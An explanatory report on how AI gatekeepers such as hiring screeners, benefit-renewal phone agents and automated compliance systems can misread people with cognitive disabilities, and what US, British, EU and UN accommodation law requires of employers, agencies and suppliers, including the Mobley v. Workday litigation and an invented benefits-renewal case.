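# Reasonable Accommodation for People with Cognitive Disabilities Who Deal with AI Gatekeepers

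## AI gatekeepers and the people they misread

Reasonable accommodation is a change to the usual way of doing things that gives a disabled person an equal chance, such as extra time in a test or a written copy of questions that other candidates only hear. US public services call it reasonable modification, and Britain calls it reasonable adjustment. The idea developed around human decision-makers, such as a recruiter or clerk who might notice that somebody was struggling and try another way. AI systems now hold many of the conversations that those people used to hold. An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that stands between a person and a job, benefit, service or place, and screens people, instructs them or enforces rules on them.

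Screening settles who goes forward. For Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, investigators tested two AI recruitment platforms that turn CVs into numerical scores, and found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently from one attempt to the next. That is a problem for every applicant. Disabled applicants also face screening out, which means rejection through a criterion that reflects a disability and not the ability the employer is selecting for. The ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties organisation, alleges that a hiring test called Emotify may do this. Applicants match facial expressions to emotions, a task that by the ACLU's account closely mirrors clinical tests for autism. An autistic bookkeeper could fail it and still keep perfect books. (The ACLU does not describe Emotify itself as AI, though the same company also sells AI video interviewing.)

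Some AI gatekeepers instruct people, telling them what they have to do and by when. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* describes "Angelica", an AI voice program that phones members of a California health plan when their Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, comes up for renewal. Angelica explains what renewal involves and books appointments. It made more than 800,000 calls between late 2025 and August 2026. County officials still decide who is eligible, but a member who misunderstands the call can miss the renewal and lose coverage.

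Gatekeepers that enforce rules also impose penalties. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers on income support can lose payments if they do not meet their obligations. *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*, by Wong and Mitchell, reports that an automated system wrongly ended the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The employment department, DEWR, later paused parts of the scheme. It resumed two of them on 26 October 2026, including cancellation for people who are required to get back in touch within four weeks and do not. The department describes an IT system running on policy and business rules, which is an older kind of automation rather than AI, though a jobseeker whose payment stops would have trouble telling the difference.

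A system can also become a gatekeeper because of where an agency puts it. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration put an AI system at the front of its phone lines to route callers according to what they say they want. *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) draws on interviews with 52 benefits specialists at 32 organisations about that year's changes. Callers to both the national number and the local offices had to get past the system before they reached staff. It "frequently does not interpret the caller's statements correctly", according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026). A specialist in the Seattle region described a client who came to her office for help because the system could not understand his speech. Interviews with advocates cannot establish how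 often this happens. They also leave out claimants who have no advocate, whom the researchers expect to fare worse.

### How cognitive disabilities change an exchange

Cognitive disability is a broad term for lasting differences in understanding, memory, attention, communication or thinking, including those that mental illness causes. Intellectual disability, a narrower term, means significant limits in reasoning and everyday skills that begin in childhood.

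The CDC's *Disability Impacts All of Us Infographic* reports that 13.9% of American adults have a cognition disability, the most common of the six types it counts. The figure comes from a telephone survey in which people say whether they have serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions because of a physical, mental or emotional condition. De Havenon, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factors Associated With the Rising Trend in Self‐Reported Cognitive Disability* that a single question of this kind captures neither cause nor severity. Leaving out people with depression also cuts the rate among adults under 40 by nearly half. The survey does not cover people in institutions and probably misses many who cannot manage a phone interview, which limits its use for planning a phone service. Rates are highest in households with incomes below $35,000, according to University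 of Utah Health's *Having Trouble Concentrating or Remembering?* (2025), and those households are the most likely to deal with a benefits agency.

A list of diagnoses is a poor guide for someone building or buying a gatekeeper. A phone agent can detect a pause or a wrong answer, but the same pause can come from dementia, medication or a bad night's sleep. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue on broader grounds in *Cripping AI* for designing around people's needs and experiences instead of diagnostic categories, whose validity clinicians dispute. Their worked cases concern deafness, blindness and stuttering, and they rely on other people's research for cognitive disability. The practical argument against using diagnoses doesn't depend on that research, and the rest of this section is organized by what happens in the conversation.

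*Slow or short answers.* Some people need several seconds to understand a question and several more to find the words to answer. Voice systems commonly treat a short silence as the end of a turn, so the agent repeats the question or moves on, and the person has to start again. After two rounds of this, many settle for "fine" or "don't know", which the system can log as a complete answer. Overlapping speech also made Angelica stop suddenly more than once in sample calls that KFF Health News heard. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a case study of voice assistant use in Down syndrome, lists speech recognition and the handling of atypical speech among the known limits of these tools.

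Some people take a question literally and miss its purpose. Asked "Can you tell me what you earn?", they might answer only "yes." Someone at home on a day off might truthfully answer "no" to "Are you working at the moment?", and the AI gatekeeper then records them as unemployed.

When an agent reads out a sentence with two conditions and an exception, then asks a question about it, the listener may remember only the last few words or may have forgotten what the call is for. Identity checks often test memory too, before people can start on what they came to do. A San Francisco attorney told Savin and colleagues that most of her clients had failed to create an online Social Security account, partly because the checks ask about past addresses and people who have moved many times cannot remember which were theirs.

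*Agreement without understanding.* People say yes to please the caller, to end the call, or to hide that they are lost. Researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the tendency to answer yes regardless of the question. It is probably the hardest of these patterns to catch, because the transcript shows the fewest signs of confusion.

A caller whose speech is disorganised or intense may jump between subjects, return to an old grievance, talk fast or shout. The caller may give all the facts the agent needs, but out of order. A system that sorts calls by their opening words will send this caller to the wrong place, and a system that watches for abuse may end the call. Sometimes the gatekeeper provokes the behaviour. Specialists whom Savin and colleagues interviewed said that clients who struggled with problem-solving and emotional regulation became especially distressed by online systems where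 they could not explain themselves to a human.

A person with a cognitive disability may miss a deadline because they don't open the letter, don't work out what date "within ten days" means, or spend those ten days in hospital. The system receives no reply, and if it is enforcing the deadline, it treats the lack of a reply as a refusal.

Clinicians associate these patterns with some conditions more than others. The table lists the usual pairings and what tends to hide them in a short call.

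| Condition | Common in an exchange | What hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual disability | Short answers, agreement without understanding, trouble with dates and amounts, missed deadlines | A friendly manner and a ready "yes" |
| Autism | Literal reading, long pauses or very detailed answers, a flat or intense tone | A wide vocabulary |
| Dementia (progressive loss of memory and thinking, mostly in later life) | Lost thread, repeated questions, pauses to find words, missed deadlines | Polite, plausible answers that fill the gaps |
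| Brain injury (from a blow or a stroke, for example) | Slow answers, lost thread, blunt or impulsive speech, missed deadlines | Normal-sounding speech until the person tires |
| Psychosis (losing touch with reality, as in hearing voices) | Disorganised or intense speech, suspicion of the caller, or very short, flat answers | Long spells between episodes when nothing seems unusual |

These are tendencies, and people with the same diagnosis differ enormously. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* warns employers that a disability "will affect each person differently". For example, some autistic people talk at length, while others use no speech. Many people have two or three of these conditions at once, and the same person may cope in the morning but not in the afternoon. *Inclusive AI for Group Interactions* (2026) cites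 research in which people with intellectual and developmental disabilities struggled to claim and keep a turn in group conversation, while carers sometimes dominated without meaning to. A caller who stays quiet while a relative talks may therefore still have plenty to say.

There is little direct evidence on how this happens with AI agents. *Interacting with Alexa* reports that research on conversational agents and cognitive disability has concentrated on older adults and neurodegenerative conditions, and that most studies of voice interfaces for people with Down syndrome were short and took place in controlled settings. Designers will mostly have to find out by testing how a renewal call goes for someone with an intellectual disability.

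### An invented case: renewing a benefit

Government agencies already run systems close to the one described below. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to the states about the US food assistance programme, lists several. Arizona's voice agent takes periodic reports by phone and transcribes the answers. Kentucky's virtual agent records the household's answers and a telephone signature. It processes the report automatically if the household reports no change, but a caseworker handles the report if it is incomplete or shows a change. More agencies will probably follow. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026) counts six agencies that have committed to AI tools for Medicaid and 21 more that are considering them, under a law that requires states to check eligibility at least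 twice a year.

This case is invented, and later sections return to it. A benefits agency uses an AI agent to renew claims by phone and chat. The agent confirms who the claimant is, asks about household and income, and reads out the changes the claimant must report during the coming year. If the claimant does not reply to two calls and a chat message within ten days, the agent closes the claim. It can make a handover, which means passing the claimant to a human who has the authority to act and a record of what was said, but only when the claimant asks for one.

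One of the claimants is Denise, who is 34 and has a mild intellectual disability. She lives alone and works part-time at a garden centre. Her sister Carol helps her with letters and so counts as a supporter, meaning a relative, advocate, care worker or legal representative who helps a person communicate or decide. In the spring Denise's hours went up from twelve a week to sixteen. The agent rings in June and asks whether her income is the same as last time. Denise says yes, as she does to most questions. The agent reads out the list of changes to report and asks whether she has understood, and she says yes again.

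If the agency's system works like Kentucky's, that first "yes" sends Denise's renewal down the automatic path, and no caseworker looks at it. If she had reported the extra hours, her renewal would have gone to a person. The agency overpays her until it checks her claim against her employer's records, and then it asks for the money back. The following June, an unfamiliar number calls twice while she is at work, she does not understand the chat message, and the agent closes her claim on the eleventh day. The invented agency is harsher than Kentucky's here, because Kentucky sends incomplete reports to a caseworker.

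### Accessibility, accommodation and lowering the standard

Agencies and vendors often confuse these three, and Denise's renewal shows how they differ. The essential requirement is what a job, benefit or rule demands, as opposed to the customary way of showing that a person meets it. The agency needs to know what Denise earns, and answering a yes-or-no question over the phone is only the customary way of telling it.

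Accessibility is design that works for many disabled people from the start, without anyone having to ask. The agency could have the agent ask every claimant one short question at a time, wait longer before speaking again, and send the list of reportable changes in Easy Read, a format for people with intellectual disability that uses short sentences, common words and usually pictures. DEWR publishes an Easy Read guide to its resumed penalties. Measures like these would help Denise, as well as many claimants who have no disability but take the call while doing something else, though Denise might still say yes to a wrong figure.

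A reasonable accommodation would go further and be tailored to Denise. The agency could accept photographs of her last three payslips in place of spoken answers, or ring at a time when Carol can join the call. The requirement would not change, since the agency would still learn what she earns, arguably more reliably. This works only if somebody notices that she needs it. Denise is unlikely to raise it herself, and if the agent asks whether she is happy to carry on, she will say yes.

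Accommodation does not require the agency to lower its standard by renewing her claim without finding out her income, or by paying her at the old rate although she now works more hours. The Department of Justice makes the same distinction for employers. They may keep standards that are job-related and consistent with business necessity, but they must provide the accommodations that let a disabled applicant meet those standards, unless this would cause undue hardship. Different legal tests govern a benefits agency, but the distinction still applies.

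The line is not always obvious, as the ten-day limit shows. An agency that has to set each month's payment by a certain date may need an answer by then, so some deadline would be part of the requirement. But if ten days is just the software's default setting, the agency can give Denise three weeks and another call with little trouble, and she still has to show what she earns.

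## Working out which legal duties apply and who carries them

Whether the agency broke the law when it closed Denise's claim depends on four non-technical facts: the setting (a job, a public benefit, or a business that serves the public), the country, the organisation that deploys the AI gatekeeper, and the company that supplies it. The first three usually determine which statute applies. The supplier becomes important once something has gone wrong and the agency and the supplier blame each other.

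The same product can fall under different laws depending on who uses it. A chat agent that interviews applicants for the garden centre where Denise works must comply with employment law. If the benefits agency used that agent to question claimants, the law on public services would apply instead. The table shows where to start. ADA stands for the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination. Section 504 is an older US law that covers federal agencies and recipients of federal money.

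| Who deploys the gatekeeper | Law to start with | Does the person have to ask for a change? |
|---|---|---|
| US employer with 15 or more employees | ADA, Title I | Usually, unless the employer already knows of the need |
| US state or local agency | ADA, Title II, and Section 504 if it takes federal money | Usually, unless the need is obvious |
| US federal agency serving the public | Section 504 | Usually, unless the need is obvious |
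| US business open to the public | ADA, Title III | Usually |
| British employer | Equality Act 2010 | No, but the employer must know of the disability or have reason to |
| British agency or service provider | Equality Act 2010 | No |
| Employer or agency in the EU | AI Act, plus national equality law | Varies by country |

### What the ADA requires of employers

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA against private employers, gives the fullest official account of how Title I applies to hiring software in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022). A condition does not have to be permanent or severe to count as a disability. A condition with symptoms that come and go counts if it substantially limits a major activity, such as concentrating or communicating, when it is active. This matters for people with psychosis,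 who may seem entirely well on the day of an interview.

Employers have to accommodate applicants as well as staff. According to the EEOC, an applicant who tells the employer that a medical condition may make a test harder has requested an accommodation, even without mentioning the ADA or using the phrase "reasonable accommodation". If the disability is not obvious, the employer may ask for medical evidence, which it must keep confidential and separate from the personnel file. If the evidence shows that the disability could make the test harder or its result less accurate, the employer must offer another format or a better assessment, unless this would cause undue hardship. If the applicant tells the vendor instead, the employer is probably responsible for the vendor's failure to act, even if it never heard about the conversation. So if an applicant tells an AI interviewer "my medication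 makes me slow in the mornings" and the software moves on to the next question, the employer has probably ignored a valid request for accommodation.

Title I also forbids employers from screening out people because of a disability, even unintentionally, unless the criterion is job-related and necessary to the business and no accommodation would let the person meet it. The EEOC gives the example of a chatbot that rejects everyone with a significant gap in their work history. Someone who stopped work for treatment would be rejected because of a disability, even though nobody asked about it. The Department of Justice warns about tools that compare applicants with an employer's current successful staff, because employers have historically kept disabled people out of many of those jobs.

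Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is. It may ask whether the applicant can do particular tasks and whether they need an accommodation for the hiring process. After an offer, it may ask medical questions as long as it asks them of everyone entering the same kind of job. An AI interviewer that makes up its own follow-up questions can easily break the pre-offer rule. If an applicant mentions a hospital stay, a friendly reply such as "I'm sorry to hear that, what happened?" is probably unlawful.

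### US public services and businesses

Title II of the ADA covers state and local governments, including benefits agencies. They must make reasonable modifications to their policies and practices where a disabled person needs them to avoid discrimination. They may not use eligibility criteria that screen out disabled people unless the programme needs those criteria. They must also communicate as effectively with disabled people as with everyone else, a duty known as effective communication. The aids that the regulations list, such as interpreters and Braille, mostly serve people who are deaf or blind. Someone with an intellectual disability often has a stronger case for a reasonable modification, such as a call from a caseworker who asks the questions one at a time.

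These duties apply whether an agency runs a service itself or through a contractor, so Denise's agency cannot hand its obligations to the company that built the phone agent. The company is usually harder to sue under Title II because it is not a public body.

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 imposes similar duties on federal agencies and on organisations that receive federal money. Title II does not cover the federal government, so a caller who cannot get past the Social Security Administration's phone system would rely on Section 504. People on parole in Washington, D.C., would also rely on it, and a federal court has applied it to supervision there. A health plan that takes Medicaid money generally has to comply too. Private businesses that serve the public, such as banks, shops and clinics, come under Title III of the ADA, which also requires reasonable modifications and effective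 communication. Federal courts disagree about whether Title III covers a business that exists only online.

American courts generally expect the disabled person to ask for a change unless the need is obvious. This seriously weakens Denise's case, because she never asks and her agency could argue that it didn't know she needed anything. That argument would be much less convincing if her file already recorded an intellectual disability, as benefits files often do, and the agency had not connected the file to the phone agent.

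### When an organisation may refuse

A US employer can refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense in light of the employer's size, resources and type of business. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), the worker or applicant must show that the accommodation looks reasonable on its face, and the employer must then prove the hardship. Public agencies and businesses can similarly refuse to provide a particular communication aid if it would impose an undue burden. A state or local agency that refuses on this ground must consider all the resources available for the programme, and its head or the head's appointee must put the reasons in writing. The agency must still do whatever it can without incurring that burden.

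Denise's agency would struggle to show any of this. A caseworker could accept photographs of three payslips by email tomorrow and read them in a few minutes. The agency could therefore accommodate Denise without changing its software, even if its supplier wants six months and a large fee to add photo uploads to the phone agent.

An agency or business can also refuse a fundamental alteration, which is a change to the nature of the service. It must prove this too. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder could ride in a cart, because walking the course was not essential to the competition. Renewing Denise's claim without finding out her income would be a fundamental alteration, but accepting her payslips would not. The ten-day limit is a harder case. If a statute fixes the date when claims lapse, the agency has a real argument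 against moving that date, though it could still start ringing Denise a month earlier.

Direct threat is a safety defence. OCWR's *Federal Case Law Update Brown Bag Outline* (2025), a summary of recent cases from the office that handles workplace rights in Congress, quotes the ADA's definition of direct threat as "a significant risk to the health or safety of others" that reasonable accommodation cannot remove. It describes *Smith v. Newport Utilities*, in which a foreman who repaired live power lines had two seizure-related incidents at work. His employer forced him to retire and pleaded direct threat, although two of his own doctors and the company's medical reviewer suggested that he could work safely. An organisation that uses this defence needs evidence about the particular person and risk, not a general belief that people with a diagnosis are dangerous.

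Nothing about Denise raises the direct threat defence. Suppose another claimant shouts at the phone agent, and the agent ends the call and marks him as abusive. Shouting at software endangers nobody, so the defence would not justify closing his claim. If he threatened to attack staff at the local office, the agency would have to assess how likely and how serious the harm was, and whether a change would deal with it, such as keeping him away from the office and renewing his claim by phone. An agency that relies on direct threat normally has to prove it. In employment cases, federal appeals courts disagree about who carries the burden, and some place it on the worker when the job itself is dangerous.

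### Which US guidance still stands

The Department of Justice's hiring guidance was still online in July 2026, but it has no legal force of its own. According to the guidance, the Department handles enforcement for state and local government employers, and the EEOC handles it for private and federal employers.

The EEOC took AI guidance off its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) mentions the deletion of a companion document on adverse impact, and the EEOC's 2022 disability document appears to have been removed at the same time. Copies survive, including one on the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's website, and the Department of Justice's page still referred readers to the document in July 2026. The document never had the force of law, and deleting it did not change the ADA. A buyer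 can use it to understand the statute but should not cite it as the EEOC's current position.

Federal enforcement has also moved away from disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group much more than others. According to CXM (2026), a trade publication, the government no longer uses the theory to prove workplace discrimination following an executive order, but private plaintiffs still can. This change may affect disability claims less than claims about race or sex. The ADA forbids criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability", so one applicant can bring a claim without statistics about a group.

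In 2024, the Department adopted a rule that requires state and local governments' websites and apps to meet a technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. It has since extended the compliance dates by one year, to April 2027 for governments that serve 50,000 people or more and April 2028 for smaller ones. The general duties in Title II apply in the meantime. The rule would cover the benefits agency's chat window but not its phone calls, and the standard does little to ensure that Denise can understand the words on the screen.

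### Britain's duty in advance and the UN convention

In Britain, Denise would not have to ask for an adjustment. The Equality Act 2010 requires organisations to make reasonable adjustments when their usual practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, and "substantial" means only "more than minor or trivial". Public bodies and service providers owe this duty to disabled people generally, so they must identify and change practices that will cause difficulty before a particular person contacts them. An agency that moves its renewals to a phone agent can foresee that some claimants will have dementia or an intellectual disability, so it cannot defend itself by saying that Denise never mentioned hers.

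*MM and DM v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013) applied this to disability benefits. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the government's work capability assessment put people with mental health problems at a substantial disadvantage, partly because many found it hard to explain how their condition affected them. The ruling did not settle which adjustment the department had to make. The Act requires only reasonable steps, which depend on factors such as cost, practicability and likely effect. British law has no separate undue hardship defence because the test of reasonableness already covers these factors, although a service provider need not fundamentally change its service. A claimant has to establish the disadvantage and identify an adjustment that looks reasonable, and the burden of proof then shifts to the organisation.

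British employers owe the duty to a particular applicant or employee rather than in advance, and only if they know, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the person is disabled and likely to be at a disadvantage. The benefits agency has to plan for Denise before she calls, while an employer's first task is to make sure that it would learn of her disability and likely disadvantage. A recruitment agent and a benefits agent built on the same software therefore need different designs in Britain.

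The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities similarly distinguishes between planning for a group and adjusting for one person. Article 2 defines reasonable accommodation as changes that a person needs in a particular case and that do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. It also treats a refusal to provide them as discrimination. Article 5 requires governments to take steps to ensure that people get accommodation. Article 9 requires governments to work on accessibility, including that of information and communication systems, whether or not anyone has complained.

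Article 12 concerns legal capacity, which is a person's standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises. Governments must give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. In Denise's case, the agency should let Carol help her understand the questions but should not treat Carol's answers as Denise's decisions. The convention binds governments rather than software companies. Britain has ratified it, but a claimant cannot sue under it directly in a British court. The United States has signed it but never ratified it.

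### The EU AI Act

An EU directive from 2000 requires employers to accommodate disabled applicants and workers. For benefits and most other services, the duty to accommodate comes mainly from national law. The AI Act adds rules about AI systems and divides the responsibilities between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's disability, age or social or economic situation in a way that distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended that effect. An agent that closed claims by asking leading questions of people who agree with everything could come close to breaching the ban, but one that was merely clumsy would probably not count as exploiting anyone. The agent's handling of Denise's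 yes about her income therefore looks more like a failure to accommodate her than a breach of the ban.

The Act treats recruitment systems, and systems that public authorities use to decide whether people get or keep essential benefits, as high-risk. Their providers will have to meet the EU's accessibility requirements for products, services, websites and apps. US disability law mostly lacks such a direct duty on suppliers. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system that only carries out a narrow preparatory task may escape the high-risk category, so a provider might argue that a phone agent merely collects answers. That would be difficult to argue about the agent at Denise's agency, because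 it closes claims by itself.

### California's rules on automated hiring

The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated hiring decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They fall under the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), the state's anti-discrimination law, which covers employers with five or more employees. The rules apply to software that makes employment decisions or helps people make them, so an employer cannot avoid them by having a manager approve each rejection. Under the rules, tools that measure reaction time and similar traits may discriminate against disabled people, and the employer may have to offer an accommodation. A game or puzzle that draws out information about a disability may count as an unlawful medical inquiry.

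Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. If somebody sues, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Under the rules, a company that recruits or screens applicants for an employer, including with automated tools, counts as the employer's agent.

### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of suppliers

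An employer that buys a discriminatory tool is responsible for using it. *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in San Francisco, tests whether applicants can also hold the supplier liable. (Complaints about two other suppliers, Criteria and HireVue, turn more on what their tools measure.)

Workday sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He claims discrimination based on race, age and disability. On disability, he alleges that some of the jobs required Workday-branded assessments and personality tests. He says these were likely to reveal mental health disorders or cognitive impairments, and that people with depression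 and anxiety were likely to do worse on them.

The court dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 because it did not show why anti-discrimination law covered Workday (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Mobley filed a new version, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let most of the case go ahead. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rests on federal law's definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of an employer. If an employer delegates a traditional part of hiring to another company, such as rejecting candidates, that company may be liable as its agent, whether a person or a program does the rejecting. Lin wrote that a spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its software to sort applicants by birthdate and discard those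 over 40, and neither would the email provider that carries the rejections.

By this test, an AI interviewer that only transcribes answers resembles the email program. If it also scores the answers and ranks the low scorers last, it looks much more like the tools Mobley describes. Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order did not decide whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

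Workday then argued that it makes no recommendations, but Lin was not persuaded. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes a feature, Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Lin reasoned that the software could still be part of the decision even if it could not reject anyone by itself. The order allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

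Three more plaintiffs joined the case after November 2025, including Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. HR Dive reported that Lin dismissed her disability claim in March 2026 but gave the plaintiffs time to correct it. The revised claim alleges that the tools pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss this claim, which Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) described as a claim that the software can weed people out over gaps in their employment. Workday's lawyers had argued that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add the new allegations, and Lin decided only that they had permission, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Whether a gap in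 a CV can stand in for a disability under the ADA remains open.

In the same ruling, Lin held that California's FEHA could apply to Workday because it allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters, even where the applicants and jobs were elsewhere. Any liability under FEHA would be direct, so applicants would not first have to prove a case against Workday's customers. She struck out a new race claim and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff. In July she refused to allow an early appeal of a previous ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

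The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to bring the case as a class action. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their figure of more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 alone. Workday filed its opposition and a motion to break up the age group on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. Workday argues that a court would have to examine its role job by job, because each customer chooses whether to enable the features and how to configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs also reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers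 that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison counts against the plaintiffs because it suggests that they did no better where the AI was off. But statements from people who were mostly unsuccessful everywhere are a poor way to detect a difference in rejection rates. Workday's own bias tests may contain better evidence, but a magistrate judge ruled in May that the plaintiffs cannot have the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that Workday's lawyers curated the data and that attorney-client privilege protects it. The company told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. An employer that wants to rely on such an assurance should ask for the results before signing the contract.

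Disability may be the hardest part of the case to argue for a whole class. Hughes's gap in employment and Mobley's difficulty with a personality test are different barriers, and a tool could create one without the other. Workday's opposition lists three features as under challenge. They match people to jobs or bring up past applicants, and none is a personality test. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

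## Checking what a screening system measures

An employer that obtains a supplier's bias tests may still not know what the software measures or whether the job requires it. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

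An employer can answer this one feature at a time, before the system sees any applicants.

1. List each feature the system scores. A feature is anything that can move an applicant's score, such as the pause before an answer or the dates on a CV.
2. Name the essential requirement that the feature stands for. If nobody who knows the job can name one, drop the feature.
3. Ask how a disability could change the score without changing the person's ability to do the job.
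4. Keep the feature, replace it with a more direct measure, or drop it.

The supplier usually has to provide the list of what the system scores, and someone who does or supervises the job should name the job's requirements. The third step needs to involve people with cognitive disabilities, since a recruiter may never have wondered why a capable person would take six seconds to answer. If the supplier won't say what its system scores, the employer has good reason to buy a different one, because it can't finish the check and would have great difficulty defending the criterion to an applicant who challenged it.

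### One job and four features

Suppose the garden centre where Denise works needs someone to pack online orders. The packer reads each order, collects the plants and tools, boxes them before the van leaves at two, and tells the supervisor if anything is out of stock. The garden centre is considering an AI interviewer that scores the four features in the table.

| Feature | What the employer hopes it shows | How a disability could change the score | Decision |
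|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of answering | Ability to finish before the van leaves | A brain injury or medication slows speech but not packing | Replace with a timed packing trial |
| Eye contact | Interest, honesty | Some autistic people look away in order to listen | Drop |
| Gaps in work history | Reliability | The applicant spent time in hospital and has recovered | Replace with a question about shifts |
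| Reading emotions in faces | Getting on with people | Autism can make this slow or difficult | Drop |

The job requires speed, but the interviewer measures how quickly applicants speak instead of how quickly they pack. Someone who needs five seconds to start a sentence may pack as quickly as anyone else. If an applicant packs too slowly in the trial, that is relevant to the job, but the garden centre should still consider whether an accommodation, such as an order sheet with pictures, would solve the problem. An employer hiring emergency call handlers could keep a test of how quickly applicants respond, because seconds matter in that job, provided that the test used realistic emergency calls and not "tell me about yourself".

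Packing boxes doesn't require eye contact. A camera also measures eye contact poorly, because an applicant who looks at a face on the screen is looking away from the lens. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviews based on interviews and Reddit posts, describes an applicant with ADHD whom a company told to keep looking at the camera throughout.

Employment gaps are harder to dismiss, because many employers believe that gaps predict something. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten language models whether candidates with gaps perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards yes. The researchers knew of no published study that settles the question, so the garden centre would have little evidence to defend the criterion if someone challenged it. It can ask every applicant whether they can work the shifts. This doesn't ask why someone has a gap, so it doesn't break the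 ban on disability questions before a job offer.

A packer deals mainly with one supervisor, who can say when she is annoyed. If the job were on the till, the garden centre would need someone who can handle customers, and could test that with a role-play in which a customer returns a dead plant. An applicant who reads faces badly might do well by asking the customer what she wants.

### Personality tests and games

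In a personality test, applicants rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, and the software compares their answers with the profile the employer wants. This is a problem for applicants with a mental illness because an honest answer may describe a symptom.

Kyle Behm's case, described by Cathy O'Neil in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), is the best-known early example. Behm left Vanderbilt University to get treatment for bipolar disorder. About eighteen months later, when he was well enough to study again, he applied for a part-time job at Kroger, a supermarket chain. He did not get an interview. A friend who worked there told him he had scored "red" on the personality test, which was supplied by Kronos. Behm had noticed that the questions resembled those on a test he had taken in hospital. His father, a lawyer, challenged Kroger and six other companies under the ADA.

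The resemblance doesn't prove that bipolar disorder lowered Behm's score. But he found out about the test only because he had a friend at the shop, and most rejected applicants don't have one.

Complaints about a newer test, Aon's ADEPT-15, make much the same argument. The trade publication Legal Dive quotes one of the test's statements: "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." An autistic applicant who agrees reveals something close to a diagnosis but very little about their ability to do the job. The ACLU (2024) says it has filed charges with the EEOC over ADEPT-15 and another Aon test, gridChallenge, on behalf of an autistic applicant who also has mental health disabilities. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, the applicant never told the employer about being autistic. The ACLU of Florida says Aon marketed its tests as "bias-free" and alleges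 that this was deceptive.

Game-based tests record how people play instead of asking them to describe themselves. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that passed through one such platform, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Its games measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current staff, used as examples of success, from that of random people in its database. The models did not recommend about 42% of applications, and hiring managers were unlikely to look at those.

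This method doesn't establish what the job requires. If the current staff react quickly, perhaps because few people with brain injuries have ever worked there, the model can learn to favour quick reactions whether or not the work needs them. Anyone checking the model's features would have to ask the employer why each trait matters, and a trait is not an essential requirement just because the current staff have it.

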